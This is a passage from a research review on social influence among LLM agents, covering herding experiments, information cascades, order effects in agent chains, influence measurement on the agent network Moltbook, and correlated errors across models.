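D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is 0 when the shares are identical. If independent agents spread their recommendations evenly over all 48 songs, and agents in one world spread theirs evenly over only 15, D would be about 1.2. The models' average was 1.19 under strong influence, about four times the figure for people in Music Lab. Under weak influence, it was about nine times the human figure.

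The 13 models differed greatly. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as either. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other eight diverged 3.2 times as far as these five under strong influence.

Parallel worlds running on the same model also ended up with very different charts. The researchers report the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Under strong influence, that difference implies that about 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to move to other songs for its chart to match another's. For two groups of 720 agents that saw no counts, the figure is about 7%. Anyone who ran the market only once would see clear winners, with no sign that a second run would probably have produced different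 ones.

### What the first thirty agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues then compared two predictors of a song's popularity. The first was the song's appeal, measured without counts. The second was its share of the recommendations from the first 30 agents in the same world, which they used to predict the choices of the remaining 690. The table gives the correlation for each, where 1 would be a perfect match.

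| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted the outcome better for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. With Gemma 3 4B, the later agents reproduced the early chart almost exactly, although that chart was only weakly related to the model's own song preferences.

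The number of agents that mattered may be smaller still, because the thirtieth agent had already seen the counts left by the first 29. The first recommendation in a world makes up the whole visible total. After a hundred recommendations, one more adds 1% to the total, and after a thousand it adds 0.1%.

This influence did not come from being well connected. Each agent saw the combined choices of everyone before it, so the agents did not differ in their number of contacts, which mattered for Baumann and Starnini's agents. The first agent's recommendations reached 719 later agents and the hundredth agent's reached 620, a similar number. All the agents in a world ran on the same model, none could write to another, and the counts did not show who had recommended what. The hundredth agent would presumably have had the first agent's influence if it had gone first.

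This makes an early agent a poor match for an opinion leader in Katz and Lazarsfeld's sense. It also makes the influence easy to remove. For example, if a company's agents vote in turn on which suppliers to investigate, the company can hide the votes until all are in.

Letting agents pick twelve titles to read instead of four lowered average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, but reduced the differences between parallel worlds by only about a sixth.

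### Whether better songs recover

An early lead may not last. Suppose 60% of agents would choose the better of two songs if both had the same number of votes. If the other song's lead lowers that share to 55%, the better song still gains more votes and eventually catches up, but if the share drops to 45%, the better song falls further behind.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes*, argues that people usually behave as in the first case. Van de Rijt reanalyzed data from earlier experiments that had given inferior options a large head start, and found that the better options gained ground every time. In a new experiment with trials long enough for the result to settle, the better option won every trial.

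Hashemi and colleagues tested for the same recovery by splitting each world's recommendations into earlier and later halves. In Music Lab, the later half matched the songs' appeal better in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The better songs might still have recovered in worlds with more than 720 agents.

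The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab's participants heard the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, whereas the agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and made recommendations to others. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. They may have understated the gap under strong influence. People strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models barely did, so some of the apparent herding among people may just be reluctance to read all 48 titles.

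Each world also contained only one model. In a mixed group, agents that mostly ignore the counts would keep recommending the songs they liked, which could help a good song recover.

### Persuaded agents as relays

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied what happens when an agent tries to persuade others and they can pass its message on. The experiment had 4,400 runs and used four models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, with ties taken from real Twitter accounts. In every run, a persuader in the most-followed position argued for the statement. In half of them, a second persuader argued against it from a distant part of the network.

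The agents could post, comment, like, repost and quote for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers asked every agent for its opinion on a seven-point scale and turned the probabilities it gave to the seven answers into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

Agents that relayed a persuader's position had typically already moved a good deal toward it. To see whether their reposts and quotes changed other agents' opinions, the researchers counted how many messages each agent saw directly from a persuader and how many reached it through another agent on that persuader's side. They then estimated how much opinion change was associated with each additional message.

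When two persuaders competed, direct messages from the one arguing against the statement were associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 toward its side over a run, depending on the model. Relayed messages from that side were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Relays therefore contributed little for most models, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro a relayed message had about the same estimated effect as a direct one. Relayed messages for the other persuader had a clear effect with only two of the four models, and that effect was tiny.

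These figures are correlations, and they are hard to interpret causally because the researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its closeness to the persuaders in the network. As a result, the agents best placed to see a persuader's messages often agreed with it from the start.

A lone persuader clearly shifted 69–83% of agents in its direction on the four sparser networks, but only 22–52% on the densest. The number of messages an agent saw hardly predicted how far it moved, perhaps because the first few messages had most of the effect. The lone persuader always had the most followers, so these runs can't be used to measure how much that position helped it.

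With two persuaders, the agents' average opinion ended close to the one their underlying model gave when asked about the same statement outside any network. Statements on climate and economic policy ended with more support than those on culture and social norms, whichever model the agents ran on. These tendencies predicted the outcome better than which persuader was involved or which posted first. Yazici and colleagues saw a similar drift toward the model's own view in groups without persuaders. Two opposing leaders may largely cancel each other out, leaving the shared model with more influence than either.

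Most of this movement was not visible in the agents' messages. Over the whole experiment, only 0.18% of messages stated that their author had reversed its opinion, although 94% of messages in the second and third rounds used a persuasive technique that a persuader had used before, such as an appeal to what others think.

### How a queue locks in

Economists have a standard account of why sensible decision-makers acting in sequence can all make the same mistake, and Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) apply it to AI in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. Each agent in their model has a private piece of evidence and sees earlier agents' decisions but not their evidence. It combines this information using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that after some finite number of decisions, all later agents make the same choice whatever their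 own evidence shows.

In one of their examples, agents decide whether a social media user spreads hate speech. Each reads different posts, and the language model classifies the evidence correctly 80% of the time. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, and an agent relies on its own evidence when the evidence overall is balanced.

The first agent says yes. If the second agent's evidence points to no, the two signals cancel out, the second agent says no, and the third is in the same position as the first was. If the second agent's evidence points to yes, it also says yes. A third agent whose own evidence points to no then has two signals for yes and one for no, so it calculates an 80% chance that the answer is yes and says yes. It would have said yes with the opposite evidence too, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer and is in the same position as the third. *Algorithmic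 Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) derives the general rule that a cascade starts once one answer leads by two.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from taking the agents in pairs. With accuracy a, both agents in a pair are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². If they disagree, the queue starts over. The chance that it locks in on the wrong answer is therefore

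(1 − a)² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

At 80% accuracy, this is 0.04/0.68, or 5.9%. A queue of a thousand agents is slightly less accurate than a majority vote among five agents that never saw each other's decisions, which would be wrong 5.8% of the time.

Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest using a more accurate language model to delay herding, because agents with better evidence need a stronger reason to ignore it. In this simple queue, however, each earlier decision is also stronger evidence, so a lead of two is always enough to start a cascade. More capable agents can herd sooner and still be right more often. Raising accuracy to 90% reduces the average number of decisions before the queue locks in from 2.9 to 2.4, and cuts wrong cascades to 1.2%.

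Agents can also delay herding by passing on their evidence along with their decisions, but Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a cascade still eventually forms if agents share their evidence with only a limited number of successors. Their result applies to agents in which a language model interprets the text and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. Language models that make the decision themselves may weigh earlier decisions quite differently.

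### Verdicts passed down a chain

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents running on the same model judged 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything the agents before it had written, and the last one made the final decision. The researchers varied only the order of the four roles.

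| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Agents using the small model agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Agents using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the first decision locks in and that larger models make this worse.

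The agreement rate alone does not show that, because four copies of a capable model may well reach the same verdict on the same application without reading one another's output. That would be a shared-model effect. Bajaj and colleagues also ran a version in which the four agents judged each application separately, but they do not report how often those agents agreed, which would have been the right comparison.

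The approval rates are better evidence of influence. Llama 70B approved almost 22 percentage points more applications in one order than in another. If the agents nearly always agreed within each order, all four must have changed their verdicts together on at least a fifth of the applications. Copies of a model that ignored one another would not change together in this way. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the main text also gives a range of 14 points for the large models.

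Separating the agents removed the effect of their order but left the final decision to a fifth agent, a judge that combined their verdicts. With the 3B model, this system approved 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Order can affect a judge too. In *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a judge chose the original answer 79% of the time when it was listed first among several candidates. Shuffling the candidates raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 26% to 35%, but also raised the share of right answers it replaced with wrong ones from 2% to 8%.

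In another experiment, influence faded along the chain. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall 31 Taiwanese legislators and a mayor. Every agent had the same large file of official evidence, and the first also read ten social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent by 0.171. The second agent, which saw the first agent's verdict and reasons but not the comments, moved by 0.105, and the third moved by 0.078, less than half the first agent's shift.

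Different answer scales could explain part of the contrast with the loan decisions. Hsu and colleagues' agents chose among seven degrees of support, so a partly convinced agent could give an intermediate answer. When an agent received a verdict that conflicted with its own reading of the evidence, it moved the verdict, on average, about a quarter of the way back toward that reading. On a yes-or-no question, a correction that small would often leave the answer unchanged, and the chain would look completely locked in.

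Most of the influence came from the reasons agents gave. When agents passed on only their position and confidence, later agents differed from their own independent judgement by 0.021, compared with 0.097 when they also received the reasons. Bajaj and colleagues' agents always received reasons.

Agents repeated the previous verdict 76% of the time if they ran on the same model as the agent before them, and 53% if they did not. Sharing a model probably explains some of this difference. Chains that used one model throughout still weakened the comments' effect, so a shared model does not by itself cause lock-in.

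### Do more capable models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general intelligence index diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Bajaj and colleagues state nearly the opposite, that scale amplifies cascades.

Much of the conflict comes from what the two experiments measured. Hashemi and colleagues compared each group with agents that had seen no one else's choices, and compared parallel worlds with one another. Bajaj and colleagues base their claim on agreement, which can rise without any herding. Their closest equivalent to comparing parallel worlds is changing the order, which had a much smaller effect in the large models, at about 22 points instead of 59. On the most similar measures, the more capable models in both experiments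 depended less on early events.

The two studies also used different kinds of models. Bajaj and colleagues compared small and large models from 2024, none of them reasoning models. The five highest scorers in the song experiment were all either reasoning models or much newer than the 2024 models, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. The three sizes of Gemma 3 allow a cleaner comparison, and they show no steady trend. Under strong influence, the correlation between popularity and appeal was 0.12 for the 4B model, 0.43 for the 12B model and 0.18 for the 27B model.

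Tests in which a group unanimously disagrees with a single model have also given mixed results on whether more capable models conform less. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral questions, the more capable models conformed 41.5% of the time and the less capable ones 91.5%. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no such pattern. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, conformed least (64%), while the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed 79% of the time. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters conformed 8% of the time, and a newer one with 27 billion conformed 39% of the time.

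The task can matter more than the choice of model. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that 23 models gave up a correct answer under pressure on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions, but on 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact without options. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that models conformed less on tasks they could solve alone. Asking them to reason step by step cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%.

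Capable models may make better use of whatever evidence they have, which would explain most of these results. They reach the same verdict more often when given a complete loan application, and hold on to their own preferences more firmly when given lyrics. In Minegishi and colleagues' label game, where the only evidence was what other agents had said, larger models followed the majority in their memory more strongly. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the weakest model conformed least in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*.

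It would predict that the same capable model herds when it has little evidence of its own and resists when it has plenty. Researchers could test this by removing details from the loan applications step by step. They would first record the verdict each agent reaches alone, then count how often it abandons that verdict in the chain and how often the abandoned verdict was right.

Even without the answer, a company can check its own pipeline by running the same cases through its agents in two different orders, several times each. If the verdict on a case depends on the order, the company should look at the evidence again.

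## Observation of live agent networks: attention and influence on Moltbook and elsewhere

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026 and that Meta later acquired. Unlike in an experiment, nobody chooses which agents meet or what each one reads. The site copies Reddit's layout. Agents post in topical communities, comment on one another's posts and vote on them, while people may only watch. Within weeks, a few agents had written a large share of the text and a few posts had drawn thousands of comments. There is much less evidence that any agent changed what the others wrote.

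An agent on Moltbook typically runs on its owner's computer through OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and visits the site on a schedule. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) attribute an agent's behaviour to the underlying model, the site's instruction files and the character description its owner writes. The public data contain posts and comments with their authors, times and votes, but not the owner's instructions, the model or a log of what each agent read.

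*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.5% of agents on Moltbook name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude. Researchers therefore cannot compare agents that share a model with agents that do not, and when two agents agree, they cannot rule out a shared model as the cause.

Registration figures are also a poor measure of how many agents take part. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts 38,830 that had posted by 8 February.

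### Writing is more concentrated than attention

Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same names, such as philosophy and technology, over Moltbook's first two weeks. The most active 1% of authors on Moltbook, about fifty agents, wrote 47.7% of the posts and comments there, while the most active 1% on Reddit wrote 13.5%. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments, and the busiest Reddit user wrote 216.

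About a third of the agents (33.8%) wrote in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. Part of this gap is an artefact, because five communities made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit. The Moltbook communities used similar language, and Goyal and colleagues traced most of the similarity to agents that wrote in several of them. Among agents that wrote in only one, topics differed between communities at least as much as on Reddit. A minority of agents that write in several communities can therefore give a whole site a uniform tone without influencing anyone.

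Comments were spread much more evenly among the agents that received them than among those that wrote them. In Li, Li and Zhou's site-wide figures, the ten most active commenters wrote about 42% of the 1.8 million comments. The ten agents that received the most comments got about 1.8% of them, and the top recipient, eudaemon_0, got 0.24%. A few agents dominated Moltbook's collective output in its first days, mainly by writing it themselves.

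Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, found a similar split in a thirty-day dataset of 11,874 agents. The most active agent wrote more than a thousand posts and 1,600 comments, yet it was not among the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion. The agent eudaemon_0 ranked first, with 3,191 comments on three posts. Most of those comments replied to a warning that the add-on files agents install carry no signature proving their origin.

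In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents held about 46% of all betweenness, a score for how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others. Mukherjee and colleagues linked two agents if both had taken part in the same burst of activity, by default one in which at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes. Linked agents may never have read each other's words, so high betweenness does not necessarily show control over the flow of information.

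An agent that joins bursts all over the site will lie on many of these paths because it links agents that never interact directly. Li, Ma and colleagues drew their ties differently, from each commenter to the agent it answered, and found that betweenness correlated strongly with how much an agent commented on others (0.875) and less with how much attention it received (0.41). High betweenness on Moltbook therefore mostly shows that an agent comments a lot.

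### Opinion leaders by centrality alone

Some researchers have nonetheless identified leaders from agents' connections in the network. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, collected 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments and scored agents by eigenvector centrality, which is high for agents with ties to other well-connected agents. They call the top scorers "key opinion leaders" and conclude that this small core drives the spread of information and trends. Li, Ma and colleagues ranked "influential agents" by PageRank a few days after Moltbook launched, with eudaemon_0 first. They suggest that agents gain influence by being useful to others.

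Neither team examined whether other agents wrote anything different after reading the supposed leaders. Both measures are based on comments, so they show at most who attracted a response.

Many comments on Moltbook may not be responses in the usual sense. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post typically arrived within 55 seconds, and that comments directly under a post shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with it. An argument classifier detected no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs it examined. None of these figures is conclusive alone, since a language model can read and answer a post in seconds and a short, apt reply may repeat few of its words. Together they suggest that much of the commenting was routine. Agents also did not return to 91.4% of the threads they had started, so there was little of the back-and-forth through which Katz and Lazarsfeld's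 opinion leaders influenced people.

*MoltGraph* reports that comments by certain agents nearly always set off further activity. In a community called crab-rave, almost every comment by three of these agents was followed by another agent's comment on the same post. But 11 posts in that community collected 4,332 comments, so almost any comment there would have been followed by another, whoever wrote it.

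Another way to look for important agents is to delete them from the network and see what remains. In AIhub's *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), the researcher Francesco Bertolotti describes doing this in a network of nearly 40,000 Moltbook accounts. Removing agents at random left the network largely connected, but removing the best-connected ones, especially those that commented on the most others, quickly broke it up. Deleting a busy commenter necessarily removes many connections, because it also deletes every tie that its comments created. Since the network only maps past comments, this method can't show what the remaining agents would have written without that commenter.

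### Different leaders every day

Li, Li and Zhou came closer to testing for leadership by checking whether it lasted. For each day, they built a network of who had commented on whom and ranked the agents by PageRank. They found the largest gap between neighbouring scores in the ranking and called all the agents above it supernodes. No day had more than nine supernodes, and which agents qualified changed from day to day.

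This rule picks out at least one agent every day, even if the top scores are nearly equal, so some of the turnover is probably noise. Single popular posts may explain some of the rest. Not every prominent agent faded, since eudaemon_0 had received the most comments over the whole period. Still, the daily rankings should have shown any stable group of leaders, and they showed no such group.

The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comment, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, which were inconsistent with one another. The lack of comments is weak evidence, because most posts on Moltbook drew none, but the references to accounts or posts that did not exist suggest that the agents had no shared idea of who mattered.

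### Before and after a comment

The most direct test of influence on Moltbook is an event study that compares an agent's writing just before and just after it comments on another agent's post. If the post influenced the commenting agent, that agent's later writing should resemble the post more than its earlier writing did.

Li, Li and Zhou took up to twenty posts that the agent had written before the comment and twenty that it wrote afterwards. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers then computed the average similarity S between each set of posts and the post that had received the comment:

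Δ = S(after) − S(before)

A positive Δ means that the agent moved toward the post, but the post may not have caused the move. Suppose a new model comes out and the whole site starts discussing it. An agent that comments on a post about the model will probably write about the model later, and might have done so without seeing that post.

To control for this, the researchers took a sample of the events and also calculated Δ for a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If similarity rose by a hypothetical 0.04 for the posts that agents commented on and 0.03 for the random ones, only the remaining 0.01 could be an effect of the encounter. In the data, the values for both kinds of post centred on zero and largely overlapped. The result was the same when the researchers compared wording instead of meaning.

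So commenting on a post did not, on average, make an agent's later posts more similar to it. This counts against widespread influence but does not rule out several narrower kinds.

The test averages over all posts that received comments, so a strong effect from one post in a hundred would hardly change the result. Opinion leaders are by definition exceptional, so the test could miss their influence. Repeating the analysis with only the most prominent agents' posts could reveal it.

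Averaging over twenty posts can also hide brief influence. If an agent took up an idea in its next post and then dropped it, raising the similarity of that one post by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.01. An agent needs forty posts to fill both windows, while the average author had written 7.5, so the test mainly covers unusually prolific agents, which may be the hardest to influence.

Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure of opinion. An agent that switches from opposing bitcoin to supporting it after reading a defence of it may keep writing about bitcoin in much the same terms. The baseline may also contain some influence, because an agent may have read some of the baseline posts without commenting on them.

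Li, Li and Zhou ran a similar test on votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and compared the three highest-scoring posts in each group with the three lowest-scoring. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should have moved toward the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. They moved no more in that direction than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

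The missing effect could mean that agents were indifferent to approval, but it could as easily mean that they never looked at their scores. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist that agents followed on each visit did not include checking responses to their own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after these data end. Over half of the posts in the study's larger dataset also had no upvotes, so even agents that looked would often have seen little difference between their best three posts and their worst.

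### Communities that attract similar agents

Some Moltbook communities developed a language of their own, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* that this is mostly not a sign of mutual influence. They followed 42 communities over 100 days, to 6 May. Posts became clearly more alike within 12 communities and clearly less alike within eight, while the site as a whole became more varied. The vocabularies of different communities also diverged.

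If agents had been adapting to their neighbours, those that stayed longest should have converged most. Li, Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not clearly converge in any of the communities that had grown more alike overall.

Newcomers, on the other hand, fitted in from the start. An agent's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the centre of the community it had chosen and 0.34 to the centre of another picked at random, on a scale where 1 is identical. Agents whose posts fitted better than average also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40. A community can therefore become more uniform without any of its members changing, by attracting and keeping agents that already fit.

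The researchers found that the agents' public profiles explained little of the match, accounting for 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity. The owners' private instructions could explain much more, but the dataset does not include them.

A first post may also be too late a starting point, because a language model can pick up a discussion's subject and tone as soon as the text is in its prompt. An agent that read ten posts in a community before writing its first would appear to have arrived already compatible, even though those posts had just influenced it. The long-staying agents would show no gradual change, because they would have adapted within minutes on every visit. To distinguish this from attraction, researchers would need to know what each newcomer had read before it wrote, or to compare its first post with its earlier posts elsewhere.

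Posts that resembled others in their community received slightly higher vote scores. Li, Han and colleagues call this conformity the strongest correlate of a post's score. They estimate that a 0.1 increase in a post's similarity to its community is associated with a score about 3% higher, after adjusting for the post's length, the agent's time on the site and other factors.

Their 42 communities may also be unusually coherent, since to be included they had to be active for at least eight weeks and attract a minimum number of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at 863 communities over a shorter period and found that 92.5% of them mixed nearly every topic, and that the one named after travel had no posts about travel.

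### A checklist that every agent reads

The clearest influence on Moltbook came from a text that no agent wrote. In the standard set-up, an agent downloads a checklist from the site's server every thirty minutes and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the checklist and two related instruction files to date six changes, then compared the agents' activity before and after each one. Three of the changes had these results:

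| Change to the instructions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | 32.9 actions per new agent on the first day | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
| About 1 March: new checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day on the whole site | 17,616 |

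These are large effects, but the comparisons have no control group. The site's software may enforce a limit even on agents that haven't read it, so the first change is weak evidence of persuasion. The fall in March followed a jump from about 12,000 to 32,000 posts a day after another change on 25 February. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the biggest community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts declined as well.

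General advice affected agents' behavior much less than explicit steps did. The instructions had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but over 97% of comments received no upvotes. After upvoting became part of the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to just 4.8%.

In the averaging models' terms, the checklist resembles a committed hub, because every agent reads it and nothing they post changes it. It appears in none of the networks researchers have drawn from comments, so a search for the most central agent will miss it. Its closest human counterpart is an employer's handbook. An opinion leader in Lazarsfeld's sense would have to pass the checklist's contents on and persuade others to follow them, but on Moltbook every agent gets them directly.

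People also shape individual accounts. Goyal and colleagues could not separate autonomous agents from those steered by their owners, and they cite research that found only a minority of active agents were autonomous. A person may therefore have told an agent what to write in a popular post. In that case the opinion leader would be human, though the post may still have influenced the agents that replied.

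How many people are behind the prominent accounts is also unclear. In *MoltGraph*, 2,328 agents are linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, while no other X account is linked to more than four. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to maintenance and testing. The 2,328 include the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion, among them eudaemon_0. The link does not prove that the founder wrote or controlled their posts, but it is a good reason to check who did before calling these agents leaders of an agent society.

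Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from their own data that no operators had many agents, because 99.99% of the X accounts they found had exactly one agent. The two findings are compatible because one account among 106,916 barely changes the percentage, however many agents it has.

### Short memories and short records

In one of the most discussed posts on Moltbook, written in Chinese, an agent asks how others cope with forgetting after their context is compressed. If an agent keeps nothing from one visit to the next, a post can affect what it writes in that session but not a week later. The event study would then show no lasting change, even if every post had a strong effect for a few minutes.

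Researchers disagree about how much the agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory across sessions, and Li, Han and colleagues found no sign of explicit autobiographical memory. But Li, Li and Zhou list individual agents' memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. Memory probably varies with how owners configure their agents. Comparing agents that keep notes with agents that don't would be informative, but the public data do not show which agents keep notes.

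Many agents also went silent before they could have led others for long. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. Two days is a short silence, so some may have come back. The records also cover short periods, and few of the analyses looked for changes in what agents wrote.

| Study | Data end (2026) | Did it test for changes in agents' behaviour? |
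|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | No |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | Yes, after comments and votes |
| Goyal and colleagues | 9 February | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 26 February | No |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | Yes, after new instructions |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 6 May | Yes, among long-staying agents |

The finding that leaders change daily comes from the site's first twelve days, when thousands of agents were arriving at once. Reputations may take longer than that to form. Bertolotti likewise says that the network's concentration and fragility could be early effects. Li, Han and colleagues used the longest of these records, which would allow a better test, but they studied language and did not track whether the same agents stayed prominent.

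### Other live groups

By contrast, Hashemi and the sociologist Michael Macy found evidence of social influence on Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents. The two results could both be right because the sites are so different. Chirper.ai had about 65,000 agents built on models that the site provided, whereas Moltbook's agents come from many owners with different set-ups.

Agents on either site may write alike just because similar agents tend to connect, rather than because they influence each other. Random assignment solves this problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an experiment on a human platform in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The operator of an agent network could run the same experiment by adding votes to randomly chosen posts.

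Influence may be easier to trace where agents give each other work, because each assignment has a named sender and recipient. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that one agent in a large group sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it, which is compatible with a true share of about 15% to 50%.

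## Tests of output similarity: what systems built on the same models share

Researchers studying Moltbook could not tell whether agents wrote alike because they had read one another or because they ran on the same model. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by questioning many models separately, so the models can't influence one another. Any agreement then comes from either the questions or something the models have in common, and only the second is a shared-model effect.

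Suppose ten firms each use an AI system to check suppliers, and each system is wrong about 10% of suppliers. If the errors are independent, all ten systems will be wrong about the same supplier in one case in ten billion (0.1^10). If all ten systems are copies of one model, they will all be wrong about the same 10% of suppliers. Each firm's error rate is 10% in both situations, so no firm could detect the difference by looking at its own errors.

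Real systems fall somewhere in between, and even slight dependence can make them much more likely to all fail together. Suppose all ten systems are wrong about the same 1% of suppliers, perhaps because they learned the same outdated fact, and make enough independent errors on the rest to bring each one's error rate to 10%. All ten then fail together about a hundred million times as often as independent systems with the same error rate would, even though the correlation between any two systems' errors is only 0.09.

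### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record every model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
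| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. This unusually close match suggests a common source, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

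Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference to how often two models gave the same wrong answer. It raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and by 6.6 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the rate was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points.

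The test questions may explain part of why models seem more alike as they improve, which would make the trend less worrying. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may come mostly from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Some may come from mistakes in the answer key, where two capable models that agree on the true answer both count as wrong. Tempting options seem to matter on other tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

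Forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These figures probably overstate the models' shared mistakes, because part of the correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters give a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, even if 70% was the best possible forecast.

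### Hard questions or a common source

Two students who have never met may both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, asked how much of the agreement between models is of this kind. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the earlier study.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

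P = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so the formula could also account for wrong options that nearly all models tend to choose. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and measured the remaining correlation.

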